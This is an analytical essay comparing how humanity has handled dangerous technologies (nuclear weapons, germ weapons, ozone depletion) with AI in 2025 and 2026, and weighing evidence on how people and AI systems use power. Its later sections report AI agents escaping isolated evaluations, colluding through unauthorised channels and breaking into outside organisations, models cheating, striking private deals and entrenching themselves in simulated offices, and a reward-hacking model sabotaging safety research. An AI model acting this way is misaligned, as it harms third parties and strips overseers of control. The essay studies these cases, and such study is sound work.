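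During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet Union had four submarines in the Atlantic whose crews could launch a nuclear attack without asking Moscow (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016, *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*). American ships dropped practice depth charges to force one of them to surface. By some later accounts, the exhausted captain wanted to fire his nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, talked him out of it. Historians still argue about how close the captain came to firing. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

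An optimist can answer that neither man was the only safeguard against war. Petrov's superiors would still have had to believe the warning and order a launch, knowing what would follow. But governments had not planned to rely on a duty officer's hunch, and another officer might have passed the warning on.

In a chapter on using case studies to assess nuclear risk, Bennett identifies twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously considered using them or might have considered it, along with thirteen close calls for an accidental or unauthorised detonation. Bennett found no known close call involving terrorists or other non-state groups. This is partly because the material for a bomb is hard to make.

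Governments did better at limiting the number of nuclear states. In March 1963, when there were four, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He then raised the figure for the 1970s to as many as 25, according to *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012). Nine states have nuclear weapons today. A 1963 American intelligence estimate, *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, examined eight countries that might build a bomb. China, Israel and India did, while Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany did not.

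State Department papers edited by the historian William Burr show that early fears that West Germany and Sweden would build nuclear weapons were unfounded, while those about China and Pakistan were more accurate. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

Several things limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, which gave them less reason to build their own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave inspectors access to civilian nuclear plants. Enrichment plants and reactors were also expensive and hard to hide. Kennedy's warning may have helped too, by frightening governments into acting. The limited spread of these weapons is the best evidence in the nuclear record that people can deliberately manage a dangerous technology, although the countries that already had them kept them.

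### Biological weapons and mirror life

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but did not provide for laboratory inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then enlarged its weapons programme, hiding much of the work inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

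In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The main evidence against that explanation is a map of the cases in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). It shows that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site to the edge of the city. Livestock farther south had died along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

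The secrecy probably led to more deaths. The military did not tell even local health officials what they were dealing with, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* notes that those officials might otherwise have saved more patients. Soviet and Russian officials denied the leak for ten years, according to The Moscow Times' *anthrax probe points to military lab*. Their false meat explanation also persuaded some outsiders. Even Matthew Meselson, who later led the investigation, found it plausible in the 1980s.

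Luck limited the damage. The wind carried the spores towards the southern edge of Sverdlovsk, away from most of the city. Anthrax also rarely spreads between people, so the outbreak ended without much help from the authorities. The same programme held smallpox, which does spread between people and could have reached other countries before anyone in Moscow admitted to a leak.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Negotiations to add them collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. So the main protection against state germ warfare is that most governments see little use for a weapon that might infect their own soldiers.

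Scientists have since shown more caution about mirror life. The proteins and DNA of every known organism twist in a particular direction, and a mirror bacterium would have all its main molecules reversed. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and few natural predators could digest it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards making such a bacterium, warned in the journal *Science* that it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody make one.

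These scientists gave up a possible discovery before it had hurt anyone, which pessimists say people don't do. They also gave up unusually little. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. No company was selling one, and chemists could continue to make single mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs. The restraint is mostly voluntary and will be harder to maintain as the techniques get cheaper.

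### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were popular in refrigerators and spray cans because they are nonflammable and nontoxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before researchers had fully established the cause of the hole.

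The treaty first cut production of the worst chemicals, and later amendments ended most of it. Every country has joined, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted.

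Several features made the problem easier than most. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, supported controls once it expected to sell substitutes. Rich countries paid for much of the change in poorer ones, and treaty members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members. Anyone who cheated released a gas that foreign scientists could measure. No army depended on CFCs to deter an enemy, so governments could obey the treaty without fearing that a rival would conquer them as a result.

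Luck helped here too. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine does. He thought that if industry had used bromine instead, severe ozone loss could have spread worldwide in the 1970s, before anyone knew what to look for. The people who chose chlorine in the 1920s and 1930s did not know that the choice mattered.

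### AI in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have known about the danger since at least 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The group that could reduce the risk was small, mainly a few American and Chinese companies and their governments.

Governments moved in different directions on AI regulation in 2025. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. The European Union began to apply its rules for general-purpose AI models, and California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In July 2026 the EU postponed its stricter requirements for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI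 Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it decided that it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Its situation resembles that of Bostrom's two companies, neither of which trusted the other to wait. It also shows how little a voluntary promise binds a company when keeping it could mean falling behind competitors.

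Companies did stop some work later in the year, after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. The company also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause in training and evaluating its most capable models. OpenAI later said this second pause had put it at a real disadvantage against competitors, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). The company also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

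On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court. A few days earlier the United States had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, similar to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Such a channel helps leaders correct misunderstandings, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

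The largest voluntary step since then came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model gains its basic abilities. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related work and training sensitive models on isolated computers to make theft harder. It had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, which is good evidence of effort but also suggests how insecure a leading developer's systems had been.

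Anthropic itself decided to delay, and it will decide when the delay ends. It continued smaller research projects, which UA.News says will make up for some of the lost time. The announcement came eleven days after a stock market listing that raised $81.3 billion, so Anthropic could afford to wait more easily than most companies. These facts don't make the delay insincere, but outsiders have no good way to check how much safer the next model will be.

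A forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that a six-week pause is "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also said their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. These figures suggest that any one developer can create little extra time compared with the thirteen years between the first scientific warning about ozone and the ozone treaty.

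Amodei now thinks that only a law can make every company comply. He wants developers to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and he wants a regulator to have the power to block releases. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. OpenAI proposed on the same day that society should limit how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and raise the limit as safety methods improve. According to Yicai, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it if that meant humanity losing control of its own future. Nobody yet knows how to measure intelligence far above the human level, so it would be hard to tell whether a company had stayed within the limit.

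Competing companies sometimes stopped profitable work in 2026, which counts against the bleakest prediction about races. But most of the stops were short, and OpenAI's followed accidents that could have been worse. By December, the two companies most willing to talk about limits were asking the American government to impose them, but the government had chosen a voluntary accord.

### What eighty years without nuclear war prove

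Eighty years without a nuclear war are compatible, at the 95% level, with a yearly risk as high as about 3.7%. If the risk were 3.7% every year, the chance of avoiding war for eighty years would be 0.963^80, or about 5%, which is the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war within the next century would be about 98%.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of one in the next 100 years |
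|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 2% | 20% | 87% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |

The years without a war are still evidence that the risk is low. They are nearly nineteen times as likely with a yearly risk of 0.1% as with one of 3.7%, so someone who first thought the two equally likely should now be about 95% confident in the lower one. Someone who instead started by treating every yearly risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely would now put next year's risk at about 1.2% and the chance of a war within a century at 55%.

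The blogger Dynomight, in *datasets that change the odds you exist*, compares 62 years without a nuclear war to surviving a few months of chainsaw juggling. The juggler's survival is some evidence that chainsaw juggling is safe, but not enough to outweigh the strong reasons for thinking it dangerous. Dynomight thinks the 62 years should modestly lower estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war.

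Near-misses are informative only if we can estimate how close they came to disaster. A post called *nuclear war anthropics* quotes a 2021 conversation in which the podcast host Julia Galef told Toby Ord that she would have given many of the nuclear incidents a 25% chance of leading to war. If all 13 incidents on the Chatham House list had independently carried that risk, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been 0.75^13, or about 2%. Galef concluded that her estimates might be unreliable, and Ord agreed that it is extremely hard to assign such probabilities after the event. At the 95% confidence level, the 13 escapes rule out an average risk above about 21% per incident, but they are reasonably consistent with a risk of 12.5% or of one in a thousand.

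A reader of Shlegeris's post suggested that some unknown "filter" stops small failures from becoming huge ones. Perhaps officers become more careful when millions of lives depend on them. Such a filter would explain why things so often seem to turn out all right, but nobody can be sure that an unidentified safeguard will also work for a new technology.

The same calculation shows how little anyone can learn about risk from AI's short history. The four years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 are compatible, at the 95% level, with a yearly risk as high as 53%. Hardly anyone thinks the risk has been that high, but their reasons don't come from this short record. AI systems have also become much more capable over that time, so experience with the early ones is weak evidence about the risk from the latest.

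### The anthropic shadow

Some writers think survival proves even less than these figures suggest, because nobody would be alive to record a fatal disaster. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that survivors will systematically underestimate the frequency of events that could have wiped them out. "Anthropic" here refers to the conditions observers need to exist, not to the AI company.

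Their example is a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in each million years and leaves humanity a 10% chance of survival. Out of 100 such planets, 50 would have no eruption over a million years, and 5 of the other 50 would survive one. Only 5 of the 55 planets where humanity survives, or one in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times higher than the rate among these survivors. If eruptions were always fatal, no survivor would find one in their planet's past, however common eruptions were.

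Ćirković and colleagues use this reasoning against a well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe because cosmic rays have hit the Earth and Moon with greater energy for billions of years without destroying them. If they had been destroyed, nobody would have been here to observe it. Ćirković and colleagues write mainly about natural dangers and note that deep history is generally of little help with man-made ones. Others have extended the reasoning to nuclear war, where it would explain why Galef's estimates each seemed reasonable but added up to something so unlikely.

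In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the shadow makes essentially no difference to such estimates. He agrees that survivors should expect to see fewer eruptions than the true chance would suggest. But their long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and he thinks the two effects cancel out. If so, the rate survivors observe is a fair guide to the true rate, provided the record is long enough.

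Imagine a million calm planets, where the chance of an eruption in each period is one in 11, and a million violent ones, where it is one in two. On both kinds of planet, each eruption has a nine in ten chance of killing everyone. After 11 periods, about 38,600 calm planets and 540 violent ones would still have inhabitants and have had exactly one eruption. Anyone with that history should think it about 70 times more likely that they live on a calm planet than a violent one, so the number of past eruptions they can see is a good guide to how often eruptions happen. How deadly the eruptions are doesn't affect these odds, because one eruption removes the same share of both groups.

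Thomas makes the point with two people, Jack and Jill. Jack lives on Earth, so he could not have found a fatal eruption in its past, while Jill lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened to Earth. Both study the same records and know the same facts. Jill should clearly judge the danger by those records. The only difference in Jack's evidence is that he knows he is Jack, and Thomas doesn't see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

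Ćirković and colleagues' argument may seem natural because inferring low risk from humanity's survival resembles a familiar mistake. A researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack learns nothing about their diet. But if the researcher had picked ten young people and all had reached 100, that would be impressive. Thomas thinks humanity's survival may be more like the second case.

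His argument depends on a disputed view about how people should treat their own existence as evidence. A commenter on Shlegeris's post used an example to show how much the choice of view can matter. Suppose that, if humans are competent, nuclear weapons have a 70% chance of leaving everyone alive, a 20% chance of leaving one person in twenty and a 10% chance of killing everyone. If humans are less competent, the chances are 10%, 20% and 70%. Someone who thinks the two hypotheses equally likely then finds that everyone has survived. One method, which leaves out worlds where nobody is alive, raises their confidence that humans are competent from 50% to only 52%. Another, which treats being alive as evidence for worlds with more living people, raises it to 87.5%, as does ordinary probability theory. *Anthropics made easy?* similarly concludes that surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was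 fairly safe.

The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for extinction, because most nuclear wars would leave many people alive to record them. If near-misses had often turned into wars in other possible histories, many observers would be living in the aftermath. The anthropic shadow is therefore a weak reason to dismiss the evidence from eighty years without nuclear war. But even if Thomas is right, eighty years is too short a record to rule out a yearly risk of a few per cent.

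### What the successes had in common

The ozone treaty and the limits on nuclear proliferation worked best, and the ban on biological weapons worked worst. Four cases are too few to establish what causes success, but some differences between them are large enough to suggest possible causes.

| | Ozone | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Advanced AI | Human enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
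| Who could do the damage | A few companies | A few states | Many laboratories | A few companies, for now | Possibly many clinics |
| Cost of holding back | Low | High without a protector | Low for most states | Very high | Moderate |
| Can outsiders detect cheating? | Yes | Usually | Rarely | Only on large projects | Often, but late |
| Time to respond | Decades | Minutes in a crisis | Days or weeks | Unknown | Decades |

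Training the most capable AI models takes enormous data centres, so inspectors could find where this happens, much as they find uranium enrichment plants. But an inspector who counts the chips in a building still doesn't know what they are computing, and a finished model is a set of files that a thief can copy. As methods improve, more companies will be able to do the same work with less equipment, so the sites may become harder to find.

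AI differs most from ozone-depleting chemicals in how much companies and countries would give up by holding back. DuPont could sell another chemical, but no substitute offers everything companies hope to get from general-purpose AI. A country that gave up AI would also worry about its defence. West Germany and Japan could do without nuclear weapons because an ally promised to protect them. Something similar might work for AI if a leading country shared the benefits with others that agreed not to race, but no country has offered that on a large scale.

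The break-ins of 2026 were useful warnings because they did limited damage and companies could investigate them. AI failures will keep providing such warnings only if later systems fail in the same visible ways. Scientists had time to respond to ozone depletion because the layer thinned gradually and their instruments could measure it, but nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring an AI system's intentions.

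Human enhancement is easier to manage in some respects, because enhanced children would take years to grow up and would be hard to hide for long. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Many countries already banned such births, and the case made researchers more cautious. But the public learned of the births only because he wanted people to know, and by 2025 American start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing.

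Parents also have a strong reason to want healthier or cleverer children, and if their own country bans enhancement, they can travel to one that allows it. Any harm might not appear until the first enhanced children had grown up, and by then clinics could have treated many more. Because the technology works slowly, regulators have decades to respond, but only if someone follows the first children closely enough to notice problems. If the danger comes from what enhanced adults later invent, rules for fertility clinics would not control it.

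## How people and AI systems behave when they have power

Davidson's case that AI rulers might be better than human ones assumes that training can make AI systems behave better than people. The existing evidence is about how people and AI systems behave with some power over others, not how either would behave if it controlled the whole world.

Two processes could explain why powerful people behave badly. Selection means that bad people are more likely to seek or get power. Corruption means that power makes people behave worse. Choosing officials by lot, as ancient Athens mostly did, removes selection but leaves corruption. Term limits and courts do more to curb corruption.

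### Leaders appointed at random

It is hard to tell from history whether power corrupts people or corrupt people seek power, because most people who held power had wanted it. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by giving power to students at random.

Their first experiment involved 478 business students in Switzerland. Each of the 162 leaders decided once how to divide real money with followers, who had no say. A leader could keep the default division, even out the payments at a small personal cost, or choose an antisocial option that gained the leader 50 points and cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a second antisocial option that gained them 150 points and cost the followers 180. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose either antisocial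 option.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The leaders with the most power were twice as likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense as those with the least, although their followers were in the same room. But power may not be the whole explanation. When a leader with three followers took the 50 points, each follower lost only 20 points instead of 60, so the harm may have seemed smaller. The fourth option also made selfishness three times as profitable, and it meant that someone choosing at random would pick an antisocial option half the time instead of a third.

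The second experiment tested whether leaders would break their own rules. Before anyone knew who would lead, 270 students said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% named the antisocial option. Everyone heard this result. Then 168 leaders each made 15 decisions in three stages. Of these leaders, 72 gained power twice, getting two more followers in the second stage and the very profitable option in the third.

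Among leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option, 47% of those whose power stayed low never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those whose power grew. Power had a clear effect, but more than half of these low-power leaders also chose an option they had not endorsed. Extra followers alone raised the estimated probability that a leader would be antisocial in all five rounds of a stage only from 20% to 25%, an increase that could be due to chance. The new option then raised it to 39%. This pattern fits temptation at least as well as it fits a change in character.

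Student leaders who scored high on honesty in a personality test made fewer antisocial choices at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the corrupting effect of power. An employer who screened for honesty might therefore appoint fewer dishonest leaders and still see power corrupt the people it appointed. The effect of power was stronger in leaders with high testosterone, though this finding comes from one group of students and only just reached statistical significance.

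These leaders earned about $59 on average and chose anonymously. They faced no rivals and held no office they could lose. Rulers have much more to gain from abusing power and may also have more to lose.

### The personalities of autocrats

Researchers have to study politicians to learn who actually rises to power. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) compared 14 elected leaders with autocratic tendencies, including Vladimir Putin, Viktor Orbán and Donald Trump, with 143 other candidates. All had run in elections between June 2016 and July 2019. After each election, about six scholars of politics rated each candidate's personality on scales from 0 to 4.

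The autocrats averaged 3.05 for psychopathy and the others averaged 2.15. Psychopathy here means callousness and lack of remorse within the normal range. The autocrats also scored higher for narcissism and manipulativeness, and lower for agreeableness and emotional stability. Nai and Toros put the difference in psychopathy at 0.67 standard deviations, but their formula assumes groups of equal size. Correcting for the actual sizes, 14 autocrats and 143 others, gives a difference of about 1.2, which is very large. The difference shrinks by nearly half when the autocrats are compared only with right-wing candidates.

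The raters may have called these leaders callous because they had watched them threaten opponents and journalists. If so, the ratings partly reflect the same behaviour that put the leaders on the list of autocrats. The list included only autocrats who had achieved electoral success, while the comparison group included candidates who lost. The list also left out rulers who never face a competitive election, such as those of China and North Korea, who are closer to the dictators that people worry about. Narcissism is also common among politicians generally. Emmanuel Macron, for example, scored above 3.5 for it.

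Several of the 14 had been in office for years when the experts rated them, so we can't tell from the ratings whether callous people seek power or power makes people callous. Probably both happen. Suppose one person in ten is ruthless and would certainly abuse great power, while the other nine would each have a 30% chance of being corrupted by it. A ruler chosen by lot would then abuse power 37% of the time. If ruthless people were five times as likely to become rulers, that would rise to 55%. If they kept that advantage but power corrupted no one, it would be 36%. With these invented numbers, removing selection helps about as much as removing corruption, and either change alone would still leave more than a third of rulers abusing power.

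### Governments that kill civilians

The worst thing rulers have done with power is to kill large numbers of unarmed people. In *Democracy, Power, Genocide, and Mass Murder*, Rummel (1995) estimated that states and other groups killed nearly 170 million such people between 1900 and 1987. He found that concentration of power best explained the killing, followed by involvement in war or rebellion, and that poverty, education and ethnic diversity did not account for it.

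Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat (2006), in *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings*, found a less regular pattern in data going back to 1820. They compared 163 episodes of mass killing in 71 countries with an index of democracy that runs from 0 to 10. Small improvements in democracy did not reliably make a mass killing less likely. Once they allowed for income, only countries that scored 10 for a whole decade had a clearly lower chance of one, by about two-thirds.

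The number of victims differed far more. The most democratic quarter of the sample accounted for 0.1% of deaths, while the less democratic half accounted for about 70 million deaths. But five episodes in China, the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany made up 71% of the total, so the death toll depends heavily on a few regimes. The sample leaves out Cambodia and Rwanda for lack of data on their income or democracy. Dictators can also hide massacres more easily, so the data may undercount killings by authoritarian governments.

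The effect of democracy on mass killing is hard to separate from the effect of wealth. Rich countries with the highest democracy scores had a mass killing in about 4% of decades. Highly democratic countries with below-average incomes had mass killings in 5 of 12 decades, though so few cases prove little. In the nineteenth century, more democratic countries were more likely to commit mass killings, mostly while taking colonies. Easterly and colleagues point out that the victims of democratic governments usually couldn't vote.

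Results also depend on how researchers define mass killing. Wayman and Tago (2010), in *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949-87*, ran the same kind of analysis on two leading datasets. Regime type generally had a significant effect on when killing began in the broader dataset, which Rummel compiled, but not in the one limited to genocide and the killing of political groups. A newer count that Fortune (2026) describes found atrocities by the governments of both India and Iran in 38 of the years from 1981 to 2022, although India held competitive elections throughout that period. However, this count treats a year with a few killings the same as a year like 1941.

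Every ruler in these datasets was human, so the data can't show whether an AI would be better or worse. They do show that human rule varies enormously and that people without a vote are most at risk. A human takeover would give one person or group the kind of power rulers have in the least democratic countries, and would leave everyone else without a vote. The average government is therefore the wrong example to use when comparing a human takeover with AI rule. If AI systems ran the world, humans might be in the position of colonised people.

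### How AI models play economic games

Researchers have begun to test AI models with the games economists use to study people. In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among the players. The group does best if everyone gives everything, but each player does best by giving nothing. People usually start by giving about half, then give less each round as they notice others holding back.

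*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared up to twelve models with human results in several such games. In the first round of the public goods game, eight of eleven models gave about as much as people do, but by the last round none did. Seven gave more than at the start, three the same, and one less. A simple program that cooperates when others do behaved much more like people, with contributions falling from 48% of its money to 7%.

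In the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other, people cooperate in roughly 20–50% of rounds. Every model in the study either cooperated far more often than that or never cooperated. This gives some support to the idea that AI systems can be less selfish than people, but the models differed too much to generalize about how AI behaves, and someone choosing a model could end up with the one that never cooperates.

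The dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split some money, is the closest of these games to the experiments on leaders. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that models tend towards an equal split, with exceptions. Human players typically give away less than a third. But economists have published thousands of papers on this game, and training data contains many of them, along with much advice to share, so a model may have learned how a fair person answers without being fair in situations it doesn't recognise.

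There is some evidence that AI models behave consistently. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) tested 20 models in a game where one player can return part of the money that another has entrusted to them. People return about 37% on average. The researchers estimated each model's expectation of how trustworthy players would be, and these estimates predicted how the models behaved in single games. However, consistency in one small game is weak evidence of how a model would govern.

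*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with samples of Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when a common good required acting together. But in dilemmas they had a stronger preference for doing nothing, even when action would do more good. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so rewording the same choice could reverse their advice. A ruler whose decisions depended on the wording of the question would be easy to manipulate. All four models are now old, and newer ones may not share this fault.

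### Models in positions of authority

Behavior in an office that can be lost is stronger evidence of how someone uses power than generosity in a single game. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) added managers, private messages and elections, one at a time, to a public goods game. It tested six models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Grok and Qwen.

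At first, Claude and GPT-4o cooperated reliably, while Qwen broke 13% of its promises. Grok's rate of cooperation rose from 16% to 100% once a manager could punish it. When the manager's job came with a salary, every model except GPT-4o began to make private deals to win or keep the job. When punishment became anonymous, models that had been honest started to cheat. Similarly, in the experiments with students, honest people took more when more was available.

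When all the players came from the same model family, the first manager they elected stayed in power indefinitely. This might be due to favouritism, or similar models might reason alike and see no reason to change managers. Either way, the elections did not check the manager's power. A government that used one company's systems as its ministers, auditors and judges could have the same problem.

S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, simulated governments in which models held official roles under different rules. A separate judging system scored more than 28,000 pieces of transcript for rule-breaking and abuse. Excluding models whose scores were already at the limit of the scale, the structure of the government influenced corruption more than the choice of model did. S P and Kumaraguru recommend stress tests, enforceable rules, records that outsiders can audit and human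 oversight before any model receives real authority. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) also examined groups of models with unequal power, and its case studies include models that exploited their position or misrepresented information.

In these results, as in the data on governments, the same kind of mind behaves very differently under different rules, which counts against the claim that the ruler's identity decides everything. The results also give reason to doubt that good training will make checks unnecessary, because some of the models that behaved well at first behaved worse when the rules made bad behavior profitable.

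### Preferences and traits that come from training

A ruler's everyday behavior may not reflect its long-term aims, so some researchers try to measure what models prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, as if they ranked outcomes on a single scale. Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

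It is unclear how much such answers mean. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that small changes in a survey's format can greatly change what a model seems to value. Forcing a model to choose also produces a preference where it would otherwise express none. Developers have good reason to look for such preferences and correct them, but nobody should assume that a model would act on its survey answers if it held power.

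In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on one narrow bad behavior can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as praising the idea that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples made clear that a teacher had asked for the flawed code, so the apparent bad intention behind the code seems to have caused it.

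In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied an Anthropic model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It later tried to sabotage a piece of safety research in 12% of trials. A trainer who accidentally rewards cheating may therefore produce a model that behaves badly in other ways. This possibility makes Davidson's worry about automatically scored training more serious.

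Good behaviour may spread as well. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, largely restored a model that had gone wrong in this way by training it on a few hundred harmless examples. But people have to notice the fault first and still be able to retrain the model, which they couldn't do after a takeover.

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) described it as the best-aligned model the company had released by nearly every available measure, but also said it probably carried the greatest alignment-related risk of any of them. Both can be true because users give a more capable system harder tasks and more freedom, so its failures can do more damage even if they are rarer. Similarly, a ruler who was kinder than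 the last one but much more powerful could pose a greater risk.

### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, some AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well a large number of agents could carry out cyberattacks in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

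METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a separate account in August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

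At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The companies paused some work after these incidents. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

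The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that agents will take access nobody gave them when it seems useful for a task. It is a small example of the behaviour predicted by the usual argument that AI might take over. It also shows that separate copies of an AI can cooperate on a large scale without permission, which weakens the hope that AI systems would be too divided to act together.

The attack doesn't show that the agents wanted power for its own sake or wished anyone harm. They had been assigned to attack computers, but they failed to stop where they should have. METR's view of their motive is also based partly on what they wrote, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what caused its behaviour. In a badly configured evaluation, a model might mistake a real company for part of the exercise, which would be a serious error of judgement but different from deciding to break the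 law.

Whether a ruler acts from ambition or excessive zeal may matter less than it seems. Officials have caused famines when they ignored everyone's rights in order to meet a target. An AI system with no wish to dominate anyone could still do great harm if it treated people's property and safety as obstacles to a high score.

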